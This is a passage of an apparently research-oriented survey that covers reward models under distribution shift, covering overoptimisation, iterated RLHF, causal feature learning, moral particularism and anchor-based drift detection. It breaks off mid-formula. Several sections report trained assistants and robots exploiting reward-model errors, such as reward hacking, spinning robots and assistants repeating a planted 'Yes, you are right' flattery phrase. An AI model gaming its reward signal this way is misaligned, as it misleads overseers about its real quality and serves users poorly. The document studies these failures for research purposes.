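How well a reward model handles unfamiliar data also depends on its type. Lin and colleagues compared explicit reward models, which developers train to output a score, with the implicit one that DPO produces as a by-product. The implicit score of a response is β log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability that the trained assistant gives the response, π_ref is the probability under the starting model and β is a constant (unrelated to the β of the earlier formulas). On familiar data the two types were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments.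 On unfamiliar data the explicit model was ahead in over 90%, and the implicit model was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst. The explicit model also gave better results in training. After two rounds of further DPO on new responses labelled by a reward model, the assistant beat GPT-4 in 13.9% of comparisons when the explicit model did the labelling and 11.1% when the implicit one did.

A year later, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) found that implicit models did worse than explicit generative ones when the tokens (the word pieces a language model reads) changed, but as well or better when the subject area changed. The 2024 result therefore does not establish a general ranking of the two types.

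A reward model's good results on a fixed set of cases are a poor guide to how well it will judge the responses an assistant produces during training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models poorly matched to the assistant, or trained on different prompts, could score well on its benchmark and in best-of-n sampling, yet lag behind when developers used them for reinforcement learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on that benchmark even correlated negatively with how much the assistant improved, and accuracy on prompts close to those used in training was a much better guide. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the same problem with responses. It compares judges trained on responses from three different models, one of them the model to be improved. Each judge got better on its own kind of data, but only training on responses from the model to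 be improved led to better results on the final task.

### Reweighting old judgements

If only the mix of cases has changed, the old verdicts are still correct, and one can reuse them by counting each case according to how common it has become. This is importance weighting. The weight of a case is its new frequency divided by its old one:

w(x) = P′(x) / P(x)

The full ratio is [P′(x)P′(y|x)] / [P(x)P(y|x)]. When the judgement function is stable, P′(y|x) equals P(y|x), so the two cancel and no new verdicts are needed. If people have changed their minds, the method only gives more weight to outdated verdicts.

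Suppose that the answers in the opening example shift to 5% with 100 words, 45% with 200 and 50% with 300. The weights are then 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, 0.45/0.45 = 1 and 0.5/0.05 = 10. Fitted with these weights, the line falls by 0.37 points per 100 words and correctly ranks 200-word answers above 300-word ones. It now wrongly ranks 100-word answers above both, but those have become rare. However, the 300-word answers make up only 5% of the original sample and carry half of the total weight, so a few careless ratings among them could change the line's slope.

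Reweighting fails altogether without overlap. If the sample contained no 300-word answers, their weight would be 0.5/0, which is undefined, and no reweighting of the shorter answers could show that people dislike padding. A system could still extrapolate from the shorter answers, but it would be relying on an assumption about the shape of the judgement function that no verdicts support.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply importance weighting to RLHF. They describe overoptimisation as covariate shift combined with a reward model that cannot represent human judgement exactly. In that situation, they show, even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's responses need not lead to the best assistant. For two responses a and b to a prompt, their weight is

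w = π′(a)π′(b) / (π(a)π(b))

where π gives the probability of a response under the starting model and π′ under the current one. Developers can calculate both, which is an advantage over most applications, where one has to estimate the frequencies.

A language model gives every possible response some probability above zero, so overlap formally holds. In practice, though, the data will not contain a response that the starting model would write once in a billion attempts. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove reflects this because it grows in proportion to the largest weight, W. One of its two terms shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a tenfold increase in W takes a hundred times as much data. W also grows quickly. If training makes every token in two 200-token responses 5% more likely, the weight of the pair is 1.05^400, or about 300 million.

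Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 300 million into 1.02. Even with this flattening, their method raised the share of a small model's summaries of posts that the gold model rated above the reference summaries, from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6%. It is less clear how much of this gain came from the weights, because the method also changes the penalty that keeps the assistant near its starting point, measuring distance from the most recent version instead of the original. In single runs, standard training reached 59.6%, the new penalty alone 67.5% and the full method 71.7%, so roughly two thirds of the improvement came without reweighting.

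Other methods try to adapt a reward model without new human judgements. In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to distinguish more sharply between the assistant's later responses while keeping the preferences it has already learned. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model continually to the current assistant's responses, and reports faster training and better results as measured by the true reward. Both papers report gains, but neither method uses new evidence about which of two unfamiliar responses people would prefer.

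### Retraining on the assistant's own responses

New human verdicts on the assistant's current responses supply that evidence. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that if developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model at each, the final gold score should increase by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. The gain shrinks with each added stage, from 0.69βd for the second to 0.41βd for the third and 0.29βd for the fourth.

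Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds, with a fixed gold model supplying new labels each time. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after three, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. This fits the predicted pattern but does not test the formula directly, because their most reliable procedure restarted the assistant from its original state in every round. That procedure also trained the reward model on the labels from all rounds, which worked better than using only the latest ones. This is expected with a stable judge, because old labels remain true. Whether to discount old preferences becomes a serious question once people's values change. When each round continued from the previous assistant, the damage from earlier overoptimisation often persisted even though the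 reward model had improved.

Retraining also creates a loop, because the assistant's responses become the reward model's next training data. A reward model that is too simple may never converge. In the invented example, refitting the line to the longer answers makes it slope downwards, so the next round of training would favour 100-word answers, which people like least.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this loop. Standard training treats the current reward model as fixed and ignores how today's responses will change tomorrow's scores. They calculate the term that it leaves out. In a simplified version, where the reward model learns from people's true scores, the correction to a response's reward is

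−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²

Here r is the reward model's score, U is the true score, and ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly one training step on a response would change that response's score. An overrated response gets a penalty because its score will drop once the reward model has learned from it. Without this term, they argue, the assistant can keep exploiting the reward model's errors, and the resulting data can reinforce them. They call this alignment collapse.

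In a simulation with a fixed true score, standard training at first moved towards the best behaviour and then drifted away, while training with the correction reached the best behaviour. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true score, and enlarging it could help standard training considerably. In a test with a small language model, another model judged answers to 817 questions. Leaving out ties, the corrected assistant won 63.2% of comparisons with the standard one. However, calculating this correction requires knowing the true preferences, which defeats much of the purpose. A version that estimates the correction from recent changes in the reward model won only 54.6%, with 374 ties. The theory also assumes that the reward model always has a single best fit, which large neural networks generally don't have. The danger is plausible and appears clearly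 in the simulation, but how often it arises in full-scale training is still uncertain.

The feedback loop is tighter when a model labels its own responses. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) studies networks that both generate images and judge whether an image fits its prompt, so a network can supply its own reward. Chen and Pan trained the generator against a frozen copy of the judge. At first, the judge's ranking of the generator's images correlated at 0.76 with an outside panel's ranking (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). As the generator moved away from its starting point, the correlation fell to 0.18.

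The frozen judge still had an 81% chance of scoring a good image above a bad one on a fixed set of old images, so a developer who retested it only on those images would have noticed no problem. The new images stayed within the range typical of the original generator, though a white truck might become a van, or a cat might turn from the window to face the viewer. Overlap is therefore necessary for a learned judge to stay reliable, but it is not enough, because optimisation can produce ordinary-looking cases that the judge scores wrongly.

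Chen and Pan also tried updating the judge on new images that it had labelled itself. Agreement with the panel recovered briefly after each update, but the peaks declined from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. Outside evidence helped. When the panel scored one image in 16 and the internal judge scored the rest, the generator did better on two benchmarks than when a comparable outside judge scored every image. The panel consisted of three programs trained to predict human preferences, so the fall to 0.18 shows that models disagreed and doesn't directly measure human opinion. But scores on GenEval, a separate test of how well images match their prompts, also fell by 7.6 points, so the decline was probably real.

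Self-labelling can sometimes improve a reward model. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained a text reward model on an assistant's new responses, using the reward model's own scores as labels and discarding responses that scored close to the average for their prompt. Its mean accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and assistants trained with it also improved. The filter may explain part of the difference from the image study, since it removes the labels most likely to be wrong. However, it cannot remove the confident errors that overoptimisation exploits.

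### A judge that stayed accurate

In November 2026, Agnihotri and Kapoor published a more encouraging result in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They built a judge that reads a solution to a mathematics problem and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. They adjusted its probabilities once, on 1,024 labelled solutions by other models, and then froze it. A much smaller language model then trained against the judge for 100 steps, and they checked its 25,600 solutions with an answer key hidden from the judge.

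The judge's calibration error on these solutions was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a conventional judge built on the same underlying model. Its average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true success rate throughout, and this gap showed no sign of the widening that marks overoptimisation. The trained model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost matching the 76.9% it reached when the answer key supplied the reward.

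So a frozen judge need not become unreliable as soon as the assistant changes, but several features of the experiment were favourable. The judge had 26 billion parameters and the model in training 1.7 billion, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models stay reliable for longer. A hundred steps may also be too few to reveal a decline. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reported one only after step 320, although steps in different experiments are not equivalent. The researchers also work for the company that built the judge. Above all, a mathematics problem has a known answer, so researchers can check the judge on every new solution, whereas nobody has an answer key for whether a blunt criticism was welcome.

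Even in mathematics, a change in the mix of cases made a judge overconfident. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the smaller model mostly failed, the judge gave that model's solutions an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. The judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but its probabilities were calibrated for a sample of mixed difficulty. They propose recalibrating it on about a hundred labelled solutions to hard problems. Labelling them is easy with an answer key but otherwise requires human judges.

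## Which features of a case can a learned judgement safely rest on?

A reward model scores a case using whatever features were useful in training. In a new setting, people may judge every complete case as before, so that P(y|x) is stable, while the probability of approval given only some features of the case changes a great deal. A learner should therefore rely on features whose relation to approval stays the same across settings, which statisticians call an invariant relation.

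An invented example about response length shows the difference. People approve of 90% of responses that answer the question and 20% of those that don't, regardless of length. Developers train a reward model on judgements of responses from two language models, A and B, and later use it on responses from a third, C. Half of each language model's responses are long.

| Source | Long responses that answer | Short responses that answer | Approval, long | Approval, short | Approval if it answers / if not |
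|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 76% | 48% | 90% / 20% |
| B | 50% | 30% | 55% | 41% | 90% / 20% |
| C (new) | 20% | 60% | 34% | 62% | 90% / 20% |

People prefer the long responses from both source A and source B, so a reward model that judges by length will look good on either. It will fail on source C, which pads its answers. Long responses led by 28 percentage points in A but only 14 in B, which was evidence in the training data that length might not be a reliable guide elsewhere. Developers lose this evidence if they mix the two sources before training.

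### Searching for relations that hold everywhere

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a procedure. Their data come from several environments, which may be experiments, places or periods. They assume that some set of features determines the judgement, apart from random noise, in the same way in every environment. Everything else about the cases may vary. The procedure has three steps:

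1. List every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether its relation to the judgement is the same in all environments. One quick test fits a single regression to all the data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.
3. Discard the sets that fail, and report only the features that appear in every set that passes.

There are four sets of features to test on sources A and B. The empty set fails because overall approval is 62% in A and 48% in B. Length alone also fails. Whether the response answers the question passes, both alone and together with length. The procedure returns only that feature because it is the only one in both passing sets.

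If each test wrongly rejects a true relation at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% chance that every reported feature belongs to the set that determines the judgement. The procedure may miss some features. With only one environment it misses all of them, however much data there is, because the empty set always passes when there is no second environment to compare.

Testing every set is feasible for a short list of named features, but 20 features already make more than a million sets, and a reward model starts from raw text. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore let a neural network find the features. Write Φ for the function that turns a case into features, w for the predictor that turns features into a judgement, and Rᵉ for the prediction error in environment e. Their objective is

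minimise Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over all training environments e, such that w is the best possible predictor from Φ in every one of them

This is hard to compute, so in practice they let Φ produce the prediction itself and add a penalty:

minimise Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The number w multiplies the prediction. If some other multiplier would reduce the error in an environment, the slope of the error at w = 1 is not zero, so the penalty is positive. The constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up for invariance.

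A model that uses only length predicts 65.5% approval for long responses and 44.5% for short ones, the averages over A and B. With squared error, the best multiplier for these predictions is 1.13 in A and 0.87 in B, so the model is penalized in both. A model that predicts 90% for responses that answer the question and 20% for the rest has a best multiplier of 1 in both, so it has no penalty.

Ordinary training would also have found the right feature here if the model could read perfectly whether a response answers the question, since length would then add no information. But even with perfect measurement, ordinary training goes wrong when the training data include an effect of the judgement. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example whose three variables can be thought of as the quality of a response, the user's rating and the warmth of the user's thanks. Quality causes the rating, with some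 noise, and the rating causes the thanks. If quality and the noise in the rating both have a variance of 10, the best-fitting linear prediction of the rating gives quality a weight of 0.09 and thanks a weight of 0.91. If both variances are 20, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95. Predicting from quality alone gives it a weight of 1 in both cases, and is the only rule that still works if a new group of users never says thank you.

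### What preference data must contain

In preference data, the misleading link may be between the responses and the people who judge them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse the collection of preferences as if it were a medical trial. The prompt and its two responses are the treatment, and the rater's choice is the outcome. The aim is to predict what people would have chosen if they had seen other texts. Recorded choices reveal this under three assumptions:

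- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one that this person would make when shown this pair.
- Unconfoundedness: which pair a person sees is unrelated to what that person would prefer.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

Unconfoundedness fails easily when users write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon and tend to like them. As an invented illustration, suppose that 80% of experts and 20% of other users approve of jargon, and that experts write 90% of the prompts that produce it. Approval of jargon in the data will then be 74%. If the assistant goes on to use jargon with everyone, and a tenth of its users are experts, only 26% will approve, even though individual opinions and each group's approval rate are unchanged.

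Developers can correct for this by estimating preferences separately for experts and others, if they know which raters are experts. Assigning prompts to raters at random makes the average right for the whole population, but that average may still suit neither group.

Positivity fails for text because almost every response is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two assumptions about latent (underlying) features. Latent sufficiency means that a limited set of features determines the reward. Some of these features describe only the prompt, such as its topic or task type, while others also depend on the response, such as correctness or length. Latent positivity means that every combination of these features can occur. People's judgements of old texts can then guide predictions about any new text with the same features. In practice, though, some combinations are rare. For example,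 few responses are both complete and short, so the data contain little evidence about how people weigh completeness against brevity.

The combinations matter because a feature may have opposite effects in different tasks. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use conciseness as their example, with a separate ideal for each task:

score = β(z − γ)²

Here z is the conciseness of the response and γ is the ideal conciseness for the task, which is higher for summaries than for creative writing. β must be negative for γ to be an ideal. If β = −1 and the ideal is 8 for summaries and 3 for stories, raising conciseness from 4 to 7 improves a summary's score from −16 to −1 and worsens a story's from −1 to −16. Because the effect of conciseness depends on the task, a model that leaves out the task can learn only an average effect, which may be wrong for both.

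They also measured what happens when features are hard to separate. They took responses already scored from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions, and chose between them using a formula that gave truthfulness a weight of ¼ and following instructions a weight of ¾. They trained the reward models on only the texts and the choices. The correlation between the two features varied across training sets.

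| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The judge was a fixed formula, so the losses in the last column cannot come from a change in values. An ordinary test would not have revealed them either, because accuracy on familiar data hardly changed. The correlation in the full data set is 0.63, close to the correlation in the third row.

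In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used conversations that raters had judged for helpfulness on some prompts and for harmlessness on others, which were written to provoke bad behaviour. Other researchers had added artificial labels so that every text was labelled for both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often the rater's aim matched the type of prompt in training, from half the time to always. When it always matched, all three of their reward models got just under 55% of the mismatched cases right, little better than guessing. Accuracy improved as the match weakened. It also helped to give the model one shared description of the text with a separate output for each aim, and to train that description to contain no clue about the aim. These reward models received each rater's aim as an input, but developers usually don't know it.

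### Models that latch on to the wrong feature

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) documented the same failure in simulated robots some years earlier, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons of robot movements, using a known reward function to generate the preferences. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

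| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data. Removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds from the reward model's input helped a lot. It did not help with the feeding task, because there the reward model had used a relevant feature in the wrong form. Nearly all the training movements approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward a smaller signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. That difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the model gave its highest scores for moving the spoon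 behind the patient's head.

Later researchers tried to build the right reliance into reward models for language. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for counterfactual invariance, which means that changing an irrelevant feature of a response, and nothing else about it, leaves the score unchanged. If z and z′ are two values of the feature, and T(z) is the prompt and response as they would have been with value z, the condition is

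r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′

Testing directly whether a feature such as length affects a response's score would require pairs such as a 100-word response and the same response in 50 words, which are hard to produce. Wang and colleagues instead group responses by the feature, for example into short, medium and long, and add a penalty to the training objective when the distribution of scores differs between groups. In a "conditional" version, they compare the groups separately among responses that raters chose and responses that raters rejected.

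To test it on flattery, they added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred response in 80% of comparisons and of the rejected one in the other 20%. They trained assistants with the resulting reward models and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With a standard reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 92.7% of the prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and the conditional version of the penalty reduced it to 19.8%.

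This shows that the penalty can suppress a chosen feature, but the feature was not clearly a fault. In every prompt the user proposed an answer, admitted to being unsure, and was right. "Yes, you are right" was true, and plausibly what an unsure person would want to hear. Learning only to avoid the phrase does not teach an assistant to tell correct users from mistaken ones.

Results on reviews were also mixed. Wang and colleagues altered three sets of reviews so that all the positive ones mentioned a particular concept, such as food. They wanted the model to classify reviews by opinion, not by concept. For restaurant reviews that mentioned price, the conditional penalty reduced a measure of bias from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy from 71% to 99%. It also reduced bias for film reviews, but average accuracy on those that mentioned the concepts fell from 74% to 58%. The ordinary penalty raised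 that accuracy from 74% to 88%. Wang and colleagues leave explaining this trade-off to future work.

A deeper problem with requiring equal scores across groups is that it can push a reward model away from correct judgements. A reward model that goes only by whether a response answers the question is invariant to padding. On source A in the opening example, it would still give long responses a higher average score, because more of them answer the question. The penalty would treat this difference as bias. Wang and colleagues derive the penalty from a causal diagram in which the parts of a response that length does not affect are statistically independent of length. That condition fails if good responses tend to be long for some other reason.

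Their method also requires developers to name the feature they want the model to ignore. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their model, CausalRM, splits its internal description of a response into a "causal" part, which alone determines the score, and a "non-causal" part. The two parts together must be enough to reconstruct the original description. A second predictor predicts people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training adjusts that part to make those predictions fail.

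The reward model CausalRM chose the better response in 85.6% of comparisons on unfamiliar mathematics data and 62.3% on unfamiliar dialogue, compared with 83.0% and 59.7% for a standard reward model. The gap was larger when Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred training responses and 20% of the rejected ones. On test data where the phrase appeared equally often in preferred and rejected responses, the standard model scored 11.4 points lower than if it had trained on clean data, while CausalRM scored 1.7 points lower.

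It is not obvious why this works. The planted phrase predicted preferences in the training data, so the objective should drive it out of the non-causal part and into the causal part, which sets the score. The main thing opposing this is a limit on how much information the causal part can hold. CausalRM also trains on one pooled data set, and Peters and colleagues' result about a single environment suggests that such data cannot show which predictive features are causes without other assumptions. The measured gains are real, but the training cannot guarantee that the features in the "causal" part are causes.

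### Asking people for their reasons

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, but a person who also gives a reason can name the feature that mattered. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use reasons to train simulated robots to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to push it. They swapped the colours in the test.

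Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a direction ψ in the space where the reward model describes movements. It then splits the description φ of each movement into a part along that direction and a remainder:

φ = φ∥ + φ⊥, where φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

Training makes the part along ψ, the stated reason, account for the preference. The strict version requires the remainder to contribute equally to the scores of both movements. A looser version requires only that the stated reason contribute more than the remainder to the difference between the scores.

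With camera images as input, a standard reward model trained on both picking and pushing got only 16.7% of the colour-swapped picking comparisons right. The opposite colours in the two tasks did not help, presumably because the model could learn a separate colour rule for each. Strict ReCouPLe got 70.7% right. Training on four tasks raised the standard model's accuracy to 53.3% and strict ReCouPLe's to 96.0%. Not every comparison needs a reason. In a version without images, accuracy on the same test was 82.0% with reasons for every comparison and 78.3% with reasons for a quarter of them. A model trained on picking alone, without any reasons, scored 54.0%.

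These are large improvements, but a program supplied both the preferences and the reasons, and the reasons were always correct. People may give a reason that sounds good instead of their real one, or mention only one of several. Someone who says they preferred a movement because the cube was larger may also care that the robot didn't drop it, and the strict version discourages the model from learning that from the same comparison. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that, in a set of tasks where the reasons varied, the strict version may have penalised legitimate differences that the stated reason left out.

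### The shared standard is an assumption

Methods that compare environments can use only the differences those environments contain. If B's responses had followed the same 80/40 pattern as A's, length would have passed every test. Splitting one data set at random creates no useful differences. Separating approved responses from rejected ones creates many, but it destroys the relation the method is meant to find. Peters and colleagues allow splits by anything the judgement does not affect, such as the date of the prompt.

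The number of environments needed can be large. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a relation that holds in more than d − r + d/r sufficiently varied training environments will hold in all permitted ones. Here d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent dimensions that the learned features keep. With 10 inputs and 5 dimensions, that means more than 7 environments. In their experiments two or three were often enough, but they could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models, which include the neural networks that developers use as reward models.

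The restrictions on which environments are permitted are a more serious problem for learning values. Peters and colleagues exclude any change in how the judgement depends on its causes. Arjovsky and colleagues allow the noise to vary but require the average judgement, given its causes, to stay the same. Both therefore assume that everyone shares one judgement function. Ovinnikov and colleagues make a similar assumption about their experts' goals.

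If the assumption is false, the search can pick out the wrong feature. Suppose source A is unchanged but the people judging B are a little stricter, approving 83% of responses that answer the question and 13% of those that don't. Suppose also that B is a better model, so that 90% of its long responses and 50% of its short ones answer the question. Approval is then 0.9 × 83% + 0.1 × 13% = 76% for long responses and 0.5 × 83% + 0.5 × 13% = 48% for short ones, the same as in A. The link between length and approval is now the same in both sources, but the link between answering the question and approval is not. If long responses are also more common in B, so that overall approval differs, Peters and colleagues' procedure will identify length as the only feature that matters.

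Such an exact coincidence is unlikely. More often, no set of features would pass. That would be a useful warning, but a developer could not tell from it whether people's standards differ or the record leaves out something they all respond to. Comparing countries or decades this way therefore cannot establish that they share a standard. A developer needs separate evidence of a shared standard before treating differences between them as noise.

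### Does a reason keep its weight?

Moral philosophers disagree about a similar kind of transfer. To test whether a factor matters, they often compare two cases that differ only in that factor. In a famous pair from Rachels's *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), a man drowns his young cousin to gain an inheritance. Another man comes to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head in the bath, and drowns while the man watches. The second man seems no better than the first, and Rachels concludes that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself.

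Kagan, in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), attacks an assumption behind such arguments, that a factor which matters in one case must matter in every case. The assumption is natural if the moral status of an act is a sum to which each factor adds its own amount. But factors may also interact. With two factors, f₁ and f₂, the simplest way to write this is

V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₁₂f₁f₂

Changing f₁ from 0 to 1 then changes the total V by w₁ + w₁₂f₂, which depends on f₂. If w₁₂ = −w₁, the first factor makes no difference when f₂ is 1. In Rachels's pair, both men want a child dead for money. Perhaps a motive that bad cancels the difference between killing and letting die, even though that difference matters in other cases, such as when a doctor could save several patients by killing another. The pair would then show only that the difference doesn't matter in that situation.

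Dancy goes further in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), defending holism about reasons, the view that a feature can be a reason for an act in one case, irrelevant in another and a reason against it in a third. That I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you had stolen it from the library. Other people's enjoyment usually counts in favour of an act, but if they enjoy watching someone suffer, their enjoyment arguably makes the act worse.

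Generalists, who think that morality rests on general principles, can reply that these descriptions of the reasons are incomplete. Having borrowed a book from its rightful owner may always be a reason to return it, and innocent enjoyment may always count in favour of an action. Dancy answers that the owner's right to the book is a condition that allows the borrowing to be a reason, rather than part of the reason itself. This dispute matters little for a system that has to learn from examples, because it must find out who owns the book either way.

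Another generalist reply, from Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, is that people learn to use words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. This would be hard to explain if right acts had no pattern in common. It is a good argument that moral judgement follows some pattern, but the pattern need not be a sum with fixed weights.

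If the weights of a case's features simply added up, developers could measure each weight in whatever cases were convenient and use it everywhere. Twenty yes-or-no features would need only 20 weights. If Kagan is right, a weight is safe to use only in combination with the other features it was tested with. Allowing every pair of the 20 to interact adds 190 more weights, and allowing all combinations brings the total to about a million. If Dancy is right, no list of weights or exceptions is certain to be complete, and a system would have to judge a new case by its overall resemblance to old ones.

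None of these views implies that P(y|x) is unstable. People may always prefer concise summaries and expansive stories, in which case their judgement of whole cases stays the same even though the value of conciseness varies. Tien and colleagues likewise note that a variable may be causal in one context and not in another. Kagan's objection seems right at least for qualities such as conciseness, and it counts against any penalty that makes a reward model ignore a feature in all cases because relying on it caused errors in some. For example, whether telling users that they are right helps or harms them depends on whether their answer is correct, so the reward model has to take correctness into account.

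## How can one tell whether the cases or the judges have changed?

After deployment, developers usually have plenty of new cases but few new verdicts, since they built the reward model to avoid asking people every time. They can detect a change in P(x) by comparing the topics, length or wording of the new cases with those of the old ones, but the cases alone cannot show that P(y|x) has stayed the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a short proof. A statistic computed from the cases alone depends only on them, so if their mix is stable, it will behave as before, whatever people now think of the cases. A monitor may raise an alarm when the cases and the verdicts change together, as *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out, but it is then responding to the change in the cases.

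### Assuming that standards have held

Developers could simply assume that people judge as they did before, and use the old verdicts to predict verdicts on the new cases. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that this assumption is not enough. Their learner has old cases with verdicts and new cases without. They consider three assumptions that might help it:

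- The old and new mixes of cases are similar.
- Some rule among those the learner can choose from is accurate in both settings.
- People judge any given case the same way in both settings (the stable P(y|x) of covariate shift).

The first two together make learning possible. The third adds nothing to them and cannot replace either one.

In one of their examples, roughly paraphrased, all the old texts have an odd number of words, all the new ones have an even number, and people disapproved of every old text. They might disapprove of every new text too, or approve of them all. P(y|x) is stable either way because no text occurs in both settings. The mix of lengths also looks almost the same in both. Whatever the learner predicts, its error rates under the two possibilities add up to 100%, so under one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

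Nobody judges texts this way, but the example shows a real difficulty. When cases are as varied as conversations with an assistant, the same case rarely appears in both settings. Almost any pattern of verdicts is then compatible with covariate shift, as Ben-David and colleagues note. To test whether standards have changed, one must group similar cases or show people the same case again.

Importance weighting, the correction that covariate shift seems to call for, can also backfire. In another of their examples, here with specific numbers, cases lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and people approved of all of them except those between 0.7 and 0.9. The learner can only choose a cut-off, predicting approval below it and disapproval above it. The best cut-off for the old data is 0.7, which is wrong only for the top tenth of the scale. Now suppose that every new case comes from that top tenth. If people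 still approve of such cases, the unweighted rule gets every new case wrong, and reweighting removes all the errors by moving the cut-off to 1. If people have come to disapprove of them, the results are reversed. A developer cannot tell these two situations apart without new verdicts.

### Asking again about the same cases

The most direct solution is to use anchor items, fixed cases that people judge again at intervals. If the verdict on a fixed case changes, the change must come from the judges or from something the description leaves out. The procedure has four steps:

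1. Before deployment, choose anchors from every kind of case that matters and record people's verdicts on them.
2. Keep the anchors and the instructions exactly as they were.
3. Later, put the anchors to people chosen in the same way as the first group.
4. Compare the old and new approval rates separately for each kind of case.

In the example of blunt criticism, overall approval rose from 40% to 70%, and the rise has three possible explanations. If only the mix of texts has changed, asking again about casual texts will still give 30% approval. It will give 67.5% if people have changed their verdict on casual writing, and 60% if there has been label shift. The last two figures are close, but the two explanations differ more on professional texts, where approval will still be 80% if only the verdict on casual writing has changed and 93.3% under label shift.

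It takes about 20 verdicts to tell a 30% approval rate from a 60% one, and more than 300 to tell 60% from 67.5%. For professional texts, fewer than 60 verdicts are enough to tell 80% from 93.3%. These figures assume independent verdicts and a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Developers who used only professional anchors would never discover that people had changed their minds about casual writing, because approval of professional texts is 80% before and after the change.

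The developer can also use anchors to detect selective feedback, provided that everyone asked has to answer. Approval would then be 30% and 80%, as in training. To distinguish selective feedback from a new mix of texts, the developer can count the texts users submit, which are still 80% casual if only the feedback is selective.

### Who drifted?

In June 2026, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, turned anchors into an automatic alarm. Companies often use one language model to score the answers of another. When the average score falls, the product may have become worse, or the judge's provider may have updated the judge without announcing it. Li's method runs two tests side by side. The main test checks whether the judge's scores for current answers have fallen. The anchor test uses 200 fixed items with human ratings from before monitoring began. After every fifth answer, the current judge scores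 a randomly chosen anchor again, and the test calculates

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

where y is the judge's score and h the human rating, both between 0 and 1. If they agree, g is 0.5.

The anchor test is a series of bets that the judge has changed. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

1 + λ(q − g)

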